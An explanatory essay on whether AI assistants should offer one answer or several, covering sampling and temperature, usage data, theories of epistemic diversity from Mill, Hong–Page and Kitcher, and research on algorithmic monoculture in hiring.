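# Should AI assistants give one answer or several? The effect on the diversity of human writing, ideas and opinions

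## How an assistant arrives at one answer, and what giving several can mean

A chat assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Someone who asks one which programming language to learn first will usually get a single recommendation with a few paragraphs of reasons. Many other people ask much the same question, and a large share of them may get the same recommendation. Researchers in several fields now study whether this makes people's writing, ideas and opinions more alike. They call such an effect homogenization, which means that people's texts, ideas or opinions differ less than in a stated comparison. One possible remedy is for assistants to offer several answers where several are defensible. Knowing where an assistant's one answer comes from helps in judging both the concern and the remedy.

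### From probabilities to a reply

An AI assistant runs on a language model, which *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines as a probability distribution over sequences of words. The assistant writes a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

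The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But many different replies can carry the same answer. "Start with Python" and "Python would suit you" both recommend Python, so the probability of the answer "Python" is the sum over all the replies that recommend it. Suppose that sum is 60%, with 30% for JavaScript and 10% for Swift, Apple's language for phone apps. The model then has three candidate answers, and the user sees one of them. If a thousand people asked the model separately, about 600 would get the answer "Python". The 60% is not the chance that Python is the right choice, because a model can give a high probability to a wrong answer.

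How the software picks each token depends on a setting called temperature (T). The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Lower values make the most likely token even more likely, and its probability approaches one as T approaches zero. Higher values bring the probabilities closer together. If each of the three languages were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would turn 60/30/10 into about 78/20/2, and a temperature of 2 would turn it into about 47/33/19. The effect on real replies is less tidy because temperature acts on every token, including those unrelated to the choice of language. A high setting can therefore garble a sentence well before it produces a new idea.

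Chance is only one reason two people get different replies. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that every conversation starts with hidden instructions from the company, and that recent assistants also fetch web documents and add them to the question. The user's wording and the earlier conversation also change which replies are likely. Whether an AI-written answer appears at all can also vary. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a study by Hu and colleagues that found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether Google showed an AI-written summary for a given query.

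A model that has only been trained to predict text can continue a question in any plausible way, perhaps with more questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often by rewarding replies that people prefer or that are correct. This tends to concentrate the probability on fewer answers.

### From a page of links to one composed answer

For about 25 years, the usual way to look something up was a search engine, which returned a ranked list of pages and left the user to read and compare them. An assistant does the reading and comparing too. Sadeddine and colleagues write that a searcher who dislikes a result can pick another from the list, whereas the user of a language model has no such choice. This slightly overstates the difference, since anyone can ask again or ask for alternatives. But the user has to think of doing so, and a fluent recommendation of Python gives no sign that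 the model would have recommended something else four times in ten.

AI assistants have very large numbers of users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google's search engine also gives composed answers. Its AI Overviews, the summaries above the links, reach over 2.5 billion people a month by Google's count, reported in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode, a conversational form of search, had more than a billion monthly users by July, and described a merger of the two features into one search experience. These totals come from the companies,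 mix weekly and monthly counts, and include many of the same people more than once, so adding them would not give a meaningful total.

Most of this traffic goes to very few systems. Rijo reports estimates by the measurement firm Comscore for seven assistants in the United States. ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Their combined share fell slightly, from 87% to 80%. Comscore gave no panel sizes or margins of error.

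People also write longer queries in Google's AI Mode, about three times the length of traditional searches, according to a Google figure cited in Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. This could make answers less alike, because a longer question usually includes more about the asker's circumstances and gives the model more basis for answering two people differently.

People mostly do not go on to other sources after reading the composed answer, although the evidence is observational. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to another site through it, compared with 9.6% for Google. However,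 sessions and queries are different units, and many ChatGPT sessions are for tasks that don't require a website, such as drafting a letter. Still, 20 to 30 weeks after households started using ChatGPT, their weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average, relative to households that started later.

The pattern within Google is similar. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15% of visits to pages without one, and that they very rarely opened the sources cited in the summary. Google may well show summaries for just those questions that need no click, so the gap does not measure the summaries' effect. Even on pages without a summary, users opened none of the many links in most visits, so it is easy to idealize how people searched before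 AI Overviews.

Links are also still in use. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 statement by OpenAI that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google. OpenAI did not count requests that ChatGPT answers without searching the web.

### What "several answers" can mean

A single-answer reply gives one candidate answer, while a several-answer reply gives two or more distinct ones, with or without recommending one. Proposals to "give people several answers" include more than several-answer replies, and they do quite different things.

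The simplest form of variety requires no change to the replies. If the software draws answers at random, different users receive different single answers, and a user might find out only by comparing answers with a friend. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mention a drawback in passing in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, which is that outputs that change from one attempt to the next confuse people and make answers harder to check.

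An assistant can instead list several answers in one reply. For example, it might suggest Python and JavaScript, with reasons for each, and Swift if the goal is an iPhone app. The model generates each item from text that includes the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating them. The items still appear in an order, and the assistant often favours one.

An interface can also show two or more complete replies side by side. Each reply is drawn separately, so two replies can give the same answer. If a model recommends three languages with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, two independent replies recommend the same language 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Three independent replies cover all three languages only about 11% of the time. Drawing the replies from different companies' models helps only to the extent that those models give different answers.

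Some designs use several assistants with different roles, for example one that argues for a plan and another that looks for faults in it. These can be different models or one model given different instructions. If they are one model, the instructions have to change the probabilities of its answers substantially, or the user gets the same opinion from each assistant in different words.

Last, the assistant can ask a clarifying question before it answers, such as "What do you want to build?" This adds a turn to the conversation, and the user may still see only one recommendation. But people with different aims now get different answers because of those aims, rather than by chance as with random draws.

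### A thousand people ask the same question

Suppose a thousand people ask which language to learn first. The model's probabilities are 60, 30 and 10%, as before, and all three answers are defensible. Individual exposure is the number of different answers one person sees, and population diversity is how much the answers people end up with vary from person to person.

The effective number measures how spread out answers are. It is the number of equally common answers that would give the same spread, and it equals e raised to the power of the Shannon entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each answer's share. If everybody holds the same answer, the entropy is zero and the effective number is 1. Three equally common answers give an effective number of 3. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.898 and the effective number is about 2.45.

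| What the assistant does | People ending with Python / JavaScript / Swift | Effective number | Answers each person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the likeliest answer | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Draws one answer at random for each person | 600 / 300 / 100 | about 2.45 | 1 |
| Lists all three, and most people take the first | 800 / 150 / 50 | about 1.85 | 3 |

Replacing randomly drawn answers with a list triples the number of options each person sees but makes the population's choices less diverse. Everyone hears of Swift, but half as many people choose it. Compared with an assistant that always recommends Python, the same list increases both the number of options each person sees and the diversity of choices across the population. Whether listing "increases diversity" therefore depends on which quantity is meant and what the list replaces.

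The result also depends on the assumption that 800 people take the first item. That figure is made up, but it is plausible that people have a strong tendency to accept ready-made answers. Liu and colleagues gave 77 participants an assistant with planted errors. Those who relied on it most copied whole sections with little editing, and they tended to accept its claims even after hesitating and asking a follow-up question. The experiment did not involve lists, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would take the first item.

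If people choose by position, shuffling the list can even out their choices. Suppose the assistant shuffles the three languages afresh for each user, and people still take the first item 80% of the time, the second 15% and the third 5%. Each language then comes first for a third of the users, so about 333 people choose each one and the effective number rises to 3. But Swift, which the model rated at 10%, now gets as many followers as Python. That is harmless if the three languages are equally good, but not worth it if the model's ranking contained information about which was better. A clarifying question might work better. If 500 people want to analyse data, 350 want to build websites and 150 want to write iPhone apps, and each follows the matching advice, the effective number is about 2.71 and the spread reflects what people need.

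Real data also show that a group can see more variety without any one member seeing more. When Shi and colleagues pooled all the website visits that came from ChatGPT, the visits were less concentrated on a few sites than those from Google. Within single households, they found no such difference. Different households probably went to different sites, but each visited no wider a range than before. This resembles the random-draw row of the table.

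Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, ran a randomized experiment in which AI answers widened the range of news topics each reader took in. For 38 days in late 2024, 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website saw either ordinary results or the same results beneath an AI answer that cited up to five articles. With the AI answer, the effective number of topics rose from 4.58 to 5.55 per reader and from 44.4 to 46.4 for the whole audience. But readers also became more similar to one another in the topics they took in, and the share who encountered at least some of the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%.

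The audience's total attention could spread out while its members grew more alike because each news reader takes in many topics. When everyone takes in more topics, any two readers have more in common, even as the audience as a whole covers a wider range. This cannot easily happen in the programming example, where each person ends up with exactly one answer. Much of the effect depends on counting the AI answer as reading. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, they found no significant difference in how concentrated an individual's reading was. They also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, without analysing its text, and they measured what readers saw rather than what they came to think.

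## Epistemic diversity and the arguments for its value

The number of different answers does not measure their quality. An assistant that recommended programming languages at random from a list of 500 would give its users a very high effective number, even if most of the languages were obsolete. Most writers on the subject want to protect epistemic diversity, which is the range of valid answers, explanations, methods and reasoned opinions present in a group or available to it.

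Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to a single system and ask what portion of the valid answers to a question its replies cover. A valid answer to a factual question is correct, and a valid proof is logically sound. For a moral question, validity may depend on values. One of their examples is the theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which has at least 200 known proofs. The most famous is Euclid's. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, no prime on the list divides the result, so the list must be missing a prime. Euler later proved the theorem quite differently, using infinite series. A class that knows both proofs has more epistemic diversity than a class that knows only Euclid's.

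The classroom example also distinguishes epistemic diversity from things that resemble it. Ten students from ten countries are demographically diverse, but all ten may know only Euclid's proof. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, call demographic differences identity diversity, and differences in how people represent and attack a problem functional diversity. The two often occur together, since background shapes what people know, but neither guarantees the other. Ten paraphrases of Euclid's proof differ only in wording. If ten students attempt the proof and each slips at a different step, their answers differ through random error and none is valid. Two students who argue over whether Euler's proof is sound, though neither has read it, disagree without adding any reason or method that the class lacked.

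Four common arguments for epistemic diversity rest on different assumptions, and they don't all support the same kind of variety.

### Silenced opinions

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued against silencing any opinion, however unpopular, whether it is true, partly true or false. If it is true, those who silence it wrongly assume that they cannot be mistaken. If it is mostly false, it may still contain part of the truth, and since the prevailing opinion is rarely the whole truth, people need the clash between the two to supply what is missing. Mill's example is Rousseau's attack on civilization, which Mill thought was further from the truth than the fashionable views of the time but contained many truths they left out. Even if the opinion is completely false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the true view as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it, and in time they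 stop fully understanding what it means.

Mill's reason for hearing an opinion, that it may be true, applies to almost every opinion, and nobody has time to hear them all. Mill was also writing about censorship, whereas an assistant that gives one opinion leaves the user free to look up the others.

The point about censorship affects only part of the argument. People need to encounter other opinions to find the missing part of the truth, or to understand why a true view is true, and legal permission to publish does not ensure that they will. Mill wrote that the received view must actually be contested, and he wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them. The point about limited time is harder to answer, because Mill offered no way to rank opinions by the attention they deserve. His argument supports keeping dissenting opinions available and teaching the serious objections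 to what people believe, but it doesn't show which objections are serious.

### Averaging guesses

Numerical guesses allow a more exact argument. By the diversity prediction theorem, which Hong and Page have also promoted, the error of a group's average guess depends on how wrong its members are and how much they differ. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, states it as follows, where the s are the n individual guesses, c is their mean and θ is the truth:

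(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(s − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(s − c)²

The squared error of a group's mean guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 120. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 400, which average 300. The mean guess is about 103.3 and the variance is about 288.9, so the squared error of the mean is about 11.1. The mean is therefore off by about 3.3, while the individual guesses are off by 10 or 20.

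The proof is short. Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the mean, plus the difference between the mean and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over everyone gives the variance plus the squared error of the mean. The cross term vanishes because differences from the mean add up to zero.

Romaniega argues that a group's diversity and accuracy both come from the same guesses, so a change in one usually changes the other. Becoming more diverse therefore may not reduce the group's error as well as becoming more accurate would. A few more groups, again with the truth at 100, illustrate this.

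| Guesses | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 110, 120 | 300 | 288.9 | 11.1 |
| 110, 120, 130 | 466.7 | 66.7 | 400 |
| 105, 120, 135 | 550 | 150 | 400 |
| 80, 110, 170 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |

In the group that guessed 110, 120 and 130, everyone is too high, and so is the mean. Spreading the guesses out to 105, 120 and 135 more than doubles the variance, but the mean stays at 120 and the average squared error rises by as much as the variance does. Spread helps when it puts guesses on both sides of the truth and the high and low errors are similar enough in size to cancel. A guess of 80 cannot offset one of 170. People who took their figure from the same source will tend to be wrong in the same direction, so asking more of them won't help.

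Romaniega accuses Page of a basic mistake on this point, citing a lecture in which Page said that a large group error requires low diversity. The group with the guess of 170 is a counterexample. But Romaniega also quotes Page's book *The Diversity Bonus*, where Page correctly warns that choosing the most varied group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals. Romaniega in turn overstates the case against diversity. One of the paper's propositions, that greater variance never lowers the maximum possible error of the mean (the average squared error), is false as stated. Replacing the guesses 110, 120 and 130 with 80, 110 and 120 raises the variance but lowers the average squared error.

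The theorem guarantees that the squared error of the mean is no larger than the members' average squared error. It doesn't guarantee that the mean is more accurate than the best member's guess, and someone who guessed 110 in the second group would have done better to ignore the others. It also doesn't apply to answers that people can't average, such as Python and JavaScript.

### Teams of problem solvers

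When averaging makes no sense, people can still take turns improving a solution. Hong and Page simulated this by placing 2,000 possible solutions on a circle and giving each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver, or agent, was a search rule made of three different step sizes between 1 and 12. An agent with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks one place ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever the new place has a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a better one. In a team, the next agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no member can improve on the result.

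Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best agents with a team of ten drawn at random. Each agent followed one of 1,320 possible search rules. Over 50 trials, the best agents reached an average value of 92.56 as a team and the random agents reached 94.53, even though the random agents were worse individually. In one representative run, they averaged 85.6 on their own, against 87.1 for the top ten. The top agents did worse as a team because they had similar rules and got stuck in the same places. When the teams grew to twenty, the random team's lead shrank from about 2 points to 0.9 because the best team had become more varied.

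Hong and Page also gave a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that for every solution short of the best, some agent can improve it, and that one agent is better on average than all the others. Under these assumptions, for some team sizes, a team drawn at random will outperform a team of the best individuals picked from a larger random draw.

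The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem is hardly more than a restatement of its assumptions. She imagined six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly bring up all six, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will bring up the best agent far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of that agent, and they all get stuck where it does. The first group therefore wins because it contains the best agent and five others, while the second contains only the best agent. Thompson also found that the theorem was false as printed. If two solutions have equal value, agents can move back and forth between them without improving, so the theorem needs a further assumption that rules out ties.

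Thompson also objected to the simulation. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two rules by the number of positions in which they differed. Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity score, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that Hong and Page's random team had won because of its randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

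Grim, Singer and colleagues answered this second objection in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They repeated the simulation on 1,000 random circles, with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. They argue that the diversity score is flawed because it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both use the same steps. When they non-randomly chose teams to cover as many different step sizes as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones. This makes variety of methods the likely explanation again.

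However, Grim and colleagues also found a limit to the original result. When every solution has a random value, an agent that does well on one circle does no better than others on the next, so the "best" agents are only lucky. The researchers then made neighbouring solutions similar in value, as they would be if small changes to a design usually had small effects. Skill now carried over from one circle to another, and beyond a fairly low level of this smoothness the team of top performers beat random teams, though by small margins. Random teams did better again when the agents could use a wider range of step sizes.

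Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, defends the theorem more broadly and thinks Thompson misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, though he finds her discussion of randomness valuable. Romaniega sides with Thompson and proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. In that theorem, the diverse team includes one agent who sometimes makes a solution worse, and a disagreement can end the search. Since each side can get its conclusion by choosing suitable assumptions, neither theorem is evidence about real teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the simulations can't reliably show when.

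Hong and Page do show that it's a mistake to judge a team by adding up its members' scores, and that a second copy of the best method may be worth less than a weaker method that fails in different places. Thompson's complaint about copies is strong for teams of people, because ten people painting a house would divide up the walls. But as she notes, ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, so the assumption about copies is less artificial when the team consists of software.

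### Settling too early

The last argument concerns whole communities over time. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that an experiment at noon on 23 April 1787 raised the support for Lavoisier's new chemistry from 0.49 to 0.51 and lowered the support for the older phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist believed and worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch to Lavoisier's that afternoon. Each would be acting rationally, but the community would have no one working on the phlogiston theory because of a difference in support of only 0.02.

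Kitcher's main example is a molecule whose structure chemists can investigate by two methods. He assumes that a method's chance of success rises with the number of people who use it, but with diminishing returns. In one version, n people have a chance p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the most the method could ever achieve and k measures how quickly it repays effort. He also assumes that everyone will recognize a correct answer and, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods never both succeed. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on method 1 is

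n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 chemists, k = 0.02, and ceilings of 0.6 for method 1 and 0.3 for method 2, the chance of success is about 52% if everyone uses method 1. Under the formula, 67 chemists use method 1 and 33 use method 2, which raises the chance to about 59%. But with only 30 chemists, all of them should use method 1. Dividing the work helps when there are many people, when a method's chance of success rises quickly as people join it, or when the methods are similarly promising.

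A community can also lose a good idea through bad luck. Suppose a standard treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows this yet. A first trial of the new treatment on ten patients has about a one in six chance of curing four or fewer. If every doctor reads that trial and goes back to the standard treatment, nobody will gather more evidence about the new one, and the mistake will last. If several doctors had run trials before hearing of each other's results, some would probably have kept using the new treatment. In 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found this pattern in simulations of scientists who choose between two methods and learn from their own and their colleagues' results. Communities that shared every result settled sooner, but more often on the worse method.

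Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. Researchers had suspected that bacteria caused them since the nineteenth century, but the idea lost favour after a large study in the 1950s failed to find any, and it returned only when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified the bacterium in the 1980s. The influence of the 1950s study is now disputed, so the example gives Zollman's simulations less historical support than it first appears to.

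Variety has a drawback here as well. Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community exploring can also delay agreement on a theory that is already successful. If the new treatment works, the patients of doctors who hold out stay ill. Zollman accepted this, writing in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* that diversity should last only long enough to keep people from discarding theories too quickly. He found that limiting what scientists hear from one another helps, as does starting them off with strong convictions, but that doing both keeps a community divided for too long.

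Muldoon and Weisberg raise a more technical objection in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*. They relaxed the simplifying assumptions in models of this family and found that the results did not hold up and could even reverse. Kitcher's formula still gives the best division under his assumptions, but it would be unwise to rely on the specific numbers it produces. The general danger also appears in a different kind of model. In the simulations of *Better than best*, groups whose members always copied the best solution they knew of could do worse than groups whose members copied any solution better than their own.

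Kitcher's argument is mainly about what people work on, and much less about what they believe. All 100 chemists can agree that method 1 is more promising while 33 of them use method 2. Similarly, an assistant could tell everyone which theory has the best support and still suggest different experiments to different researchers.

### When agreement is a success

Some people do believe the Earth is flat, but their disagreement with everyone else adds no epistemic diversity because their answer is not valid. Mill would still have let them publish, and a pupil who can explain why the Earth casts a round shadow on the Moon understands the Earth's shape better than one who has only memorized that it is round. Neither point justifies presenting a flat Earth as one of two options, which would be false balance.

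It is hard to decide what counts as valid. Kirsten and colleagues leave this to an outside judge, but in the 1930s most geologists would have judged that continental drift failed. They had seemingly rigorous calculations that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks it was good for geology that a few people, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. So the number of supporters cannot be the test. Du Toit could point to matching rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic, which his opponents had to explain in some other way, whereas flat-earthers have no comparable evidence.

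In medicine, the right amount of variety depends on who is asking. Someone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin, and offering them a range of opinions on whether to take it could kill them. Several answers are still useful on whether to use a pump or injections, since these suit different lives. Researchers, by contrast, can test an unlikely idea without staking a patient's health on it, and the ulcer case shows why a few of them should keep doing so even when the textbooks agree.

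All 200 proofs show that there are infinitely many primes, and it is good that everyone agrees on this. But the proofs differ in what else they teach. Euler's method, for example, also gives information about how densely the primes are spread, and it opened up a branch of number theory. A student who needs one proof by tomorrow loses nothing by getting Euclid's, but if a whole generation of students got only Euclid's, they would lose the ideas in the other proofs.

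In a moral dispute such as the one over assisted dying, one person may give most weight to a patient's right to choose, and another to the danger that sick people will feel pressured to die. The mathematical arguments don't help much here, because there is no known true value to average towards, and Hong and Page assume that all members of a team rank solutions in the same way. Romaniega, drawing on the philosopher Gerald Gaus, notes that people who apply different standards have no reason to arrive at the same proposal. Mill's point about partial truths fits this case best, since each side sees something that the other tends to neglect. Moral agreement can still be an achievement, as the near-universal rejection of slavery is, and adding defenders of slavery would not improve it.

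Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and thought that number could almost serve as a measure of human well-being. But he regretted that people would lose real opponents to argue with, and he wanted teachers to make up for this by putting the other side's case to their students. He thought people could rely on an opinion when others had had every chance to refute it and had failed. So it matters how people came to agree, and whether contrary evidence could still change their minds. Chemists gave up phlogiston over about thirty years, while Joseph Priestley and a few others kept defending it. In Kitcher's imaginary version, they all give it up in an afternoon, though a survey taken in 1804 would have found the same agreement in both cases.

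## Algorithmic monoculture: what happens when many people rely on one system

If the members of a group all take their answers from the same source, the group can lose epistemic diversity even when no one silences an opinion. Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many people or institutions on the same system, or on systems that behave alike, for the same kind of decision. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field has the same crop. Most of the theory is about hiring, because many companies use software to rank applicants. Only some of that theory applies to people who ask an assistant for advice.

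### Two firms and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared system can lower the quality of decisions even in ordinary times, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. The comparison with farming, by contrast, suggests that a shared system does harm only when something unusual goes wrong. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, without knowing each applicant's true value to an employer. A firm can rank the applicants itself, making errors that are independent of the other firm's, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Social welfare is the total true value of the people they hire.

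A made-up case with three applicants shows what can go wrong. One applicant is excellent and the other two are worth nothing to the firms. A firm's own ranking puts the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm puts the same applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. Under both methods, each weak applicant is equally likely to rank above the other.

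If both firms use their own rankings, the one that hires first gets the excellent applicant 60% of the time. Otherwise it hires a weak applicant, and the second firm chooses between the excellent applicant and the remaining weak one. The second firm then chooses correctly 70% of the time, because its ranking puts the excellent applicant first 60% of the time and second 20% of the time, and in half of those second-place cases the first firm has already hired the weak applicant ranked above them. So one of the firms hires the excellent applicant 88% of the time (60% plus 70% of the other 40%). If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent applicant whenever the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which is 85% of the time. The table gives the chance that a particular firm hires the excellent applicant.

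| This firm uses | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant falls from 44% to 42.5%. The algorithm's first choice is wrong less often than a firm's own. But when it is wrong, a second firm using the same list finds the excellent applicant only half the time, compared with 70% if it made its own ranking.

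Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. A firm that hires second therefore prefers a new independent ranking to reusing its rival's. Second, a firm does better when it hires after a less accurate rival, because that rival leaves better candidates behind.

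In the proof, the algorithm gradually becomes more accurate, and one firm's rival already uses it. When the algorithm is only as accurate as the firm's own ranking, the firm prefers to rank for itself. When the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers to use it too. At some accuracy in between, the firm gains nothing by adopting the algorithm, and it would be better off if its rival used a less accurate ranking. So if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms choose it, even though both would do better if neither had it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

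The losses in their examples are small. In one, with three applicants, sharing a ranking leaves welfare about 4% lower than if both firms had ranked for themselves. In another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm's expected gain falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. The damage can be much worse if a bad hire costs a firm more than the hire produces. But under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing does no harm, because the next name on a shared list is as good as the first name on a fresh one. Sharing is also better once the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a bound on the welfare loss in a hiring market with advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

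### Errors in common

Hiring combines shared errors with rivalry, and it helps to look at the errors alone. Suppose three people decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each follows an adviser who is right 70% of the time. If the advisers err independently, the chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If all three people use the same adviser, their votes are identical, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. As in the diversity prediction theorem, errors have to differ before they can cancel. But a single shared adviser who is right 80% of the time is more accurate than either arrangement. A majority of five independent 70% advisers would be more accurate still, at 83.7%.

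Real advisers are rarely independent. If the three advisers all repeat the same source half the time and otherwise err independently, the majority is right only 74.2% of the time.

The gain also depends on people pooling their answers. If the three people act separately, an average of 2.1 of them are right whether or not they share an adviser. But all three are wrong 30% of the time with a shared adviser, compared with 2.7% of the time with independent advisers.

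### Rejected everywhere

When several systems make decisions about people, they can all fail the same person. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenization and measures it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A value of 1 means that these shared failures are no more common than independence would predict. The shared adviser would score about 11 (0.30 divided by 0.027). To show that the risk is realistic, the paper notes that 700 companies used hiring software from one supplier, HireVue.

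Their experiments tested whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people. In one, they used US census data to train models that predicted whether someone had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate random samples of equal size. Sharing records usually increased the overlap in failures, while error rates stayed almost the same, so checking each system's accuracy separately would have missed the difference. The excess overlap was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group bias could miss it too.

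The results were mixed for systems built on one foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. With images, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on a shared foundation, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. With text, the overlap was highest when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top, which fit the prediction. All these failures were classification errors, such as misjudging whether a celebrity in a photograph wore earrings, rather than actual rejections by employers.

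Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the common objections are weaker than they look. Raghavan also helped develop the two-firm model. Their main reply to the worry about exclusion is that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If two firms each hire one of three applicants, one applicant ends up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Rejection by the first firm also doesn't mean rejection by the second, because once the first firm has hired its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the shared list.

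A critic could answer that a shared algorithm might exclude a whole social group. Suppose 100 people apply to 90 firms with one job each. Under a shared ranking, a group ends up with no jobs only if all its members are in the bottom ten places. With 90 different algorithms, a group can be shut out even if none of them ranks it that low, because someone whom all 90 rank second gets no job if each has a different first choice. Which arrangement is riskier depends on the algorithms. Sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out if every available algorithm puts all of some group in the bottom ten, but prevents it if none does. In the second case, a mixture of algorithms could still shut a group out by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when it comes from a single algorithm.

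They also consider whether the same people would be out of work every year. A sensible algorithm accounts for new qualifications and recent performance, so its ranking changes. But when firms use different algorithms, someone can stay jobless even if every ranking reverses. If two firms each hire one person, and one ranks three applicants A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A, then B isn't hired. If both rankings reverse the next year, B still isn't hired.

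Another objection is that applicants who get the same score everywhere might be unable to improve their chances after a rejection. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this is only true if the algorithm relies on things people can't change, and that varied systems favour those with the means to send many applications. A further objection is that a single algorithm might be easier to game, since everyone has the same target. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can also game one firm's algorithm among many, and that averaging many algorithms into one shared score would make tricks aimed at any one of them less useful.

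Even if a fixed number of jobs means that the same number of people miss out, it still matters whether firms turn away the right ones. Hedden and Raghavan concede more on this point. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate, but firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. This shows that a shared system does worse when it has too little information, and that it can avoid this by combining many sources. But somebody must keep producing the separate estimates, which Hedden and Raghavan admit may not be practical. They also expect firms to look for information their rivals lack, and cite a result that when firms choose freely, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. A factor of two would be a serious loss, but they think the gap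 can be much smaller outside contrived cases.

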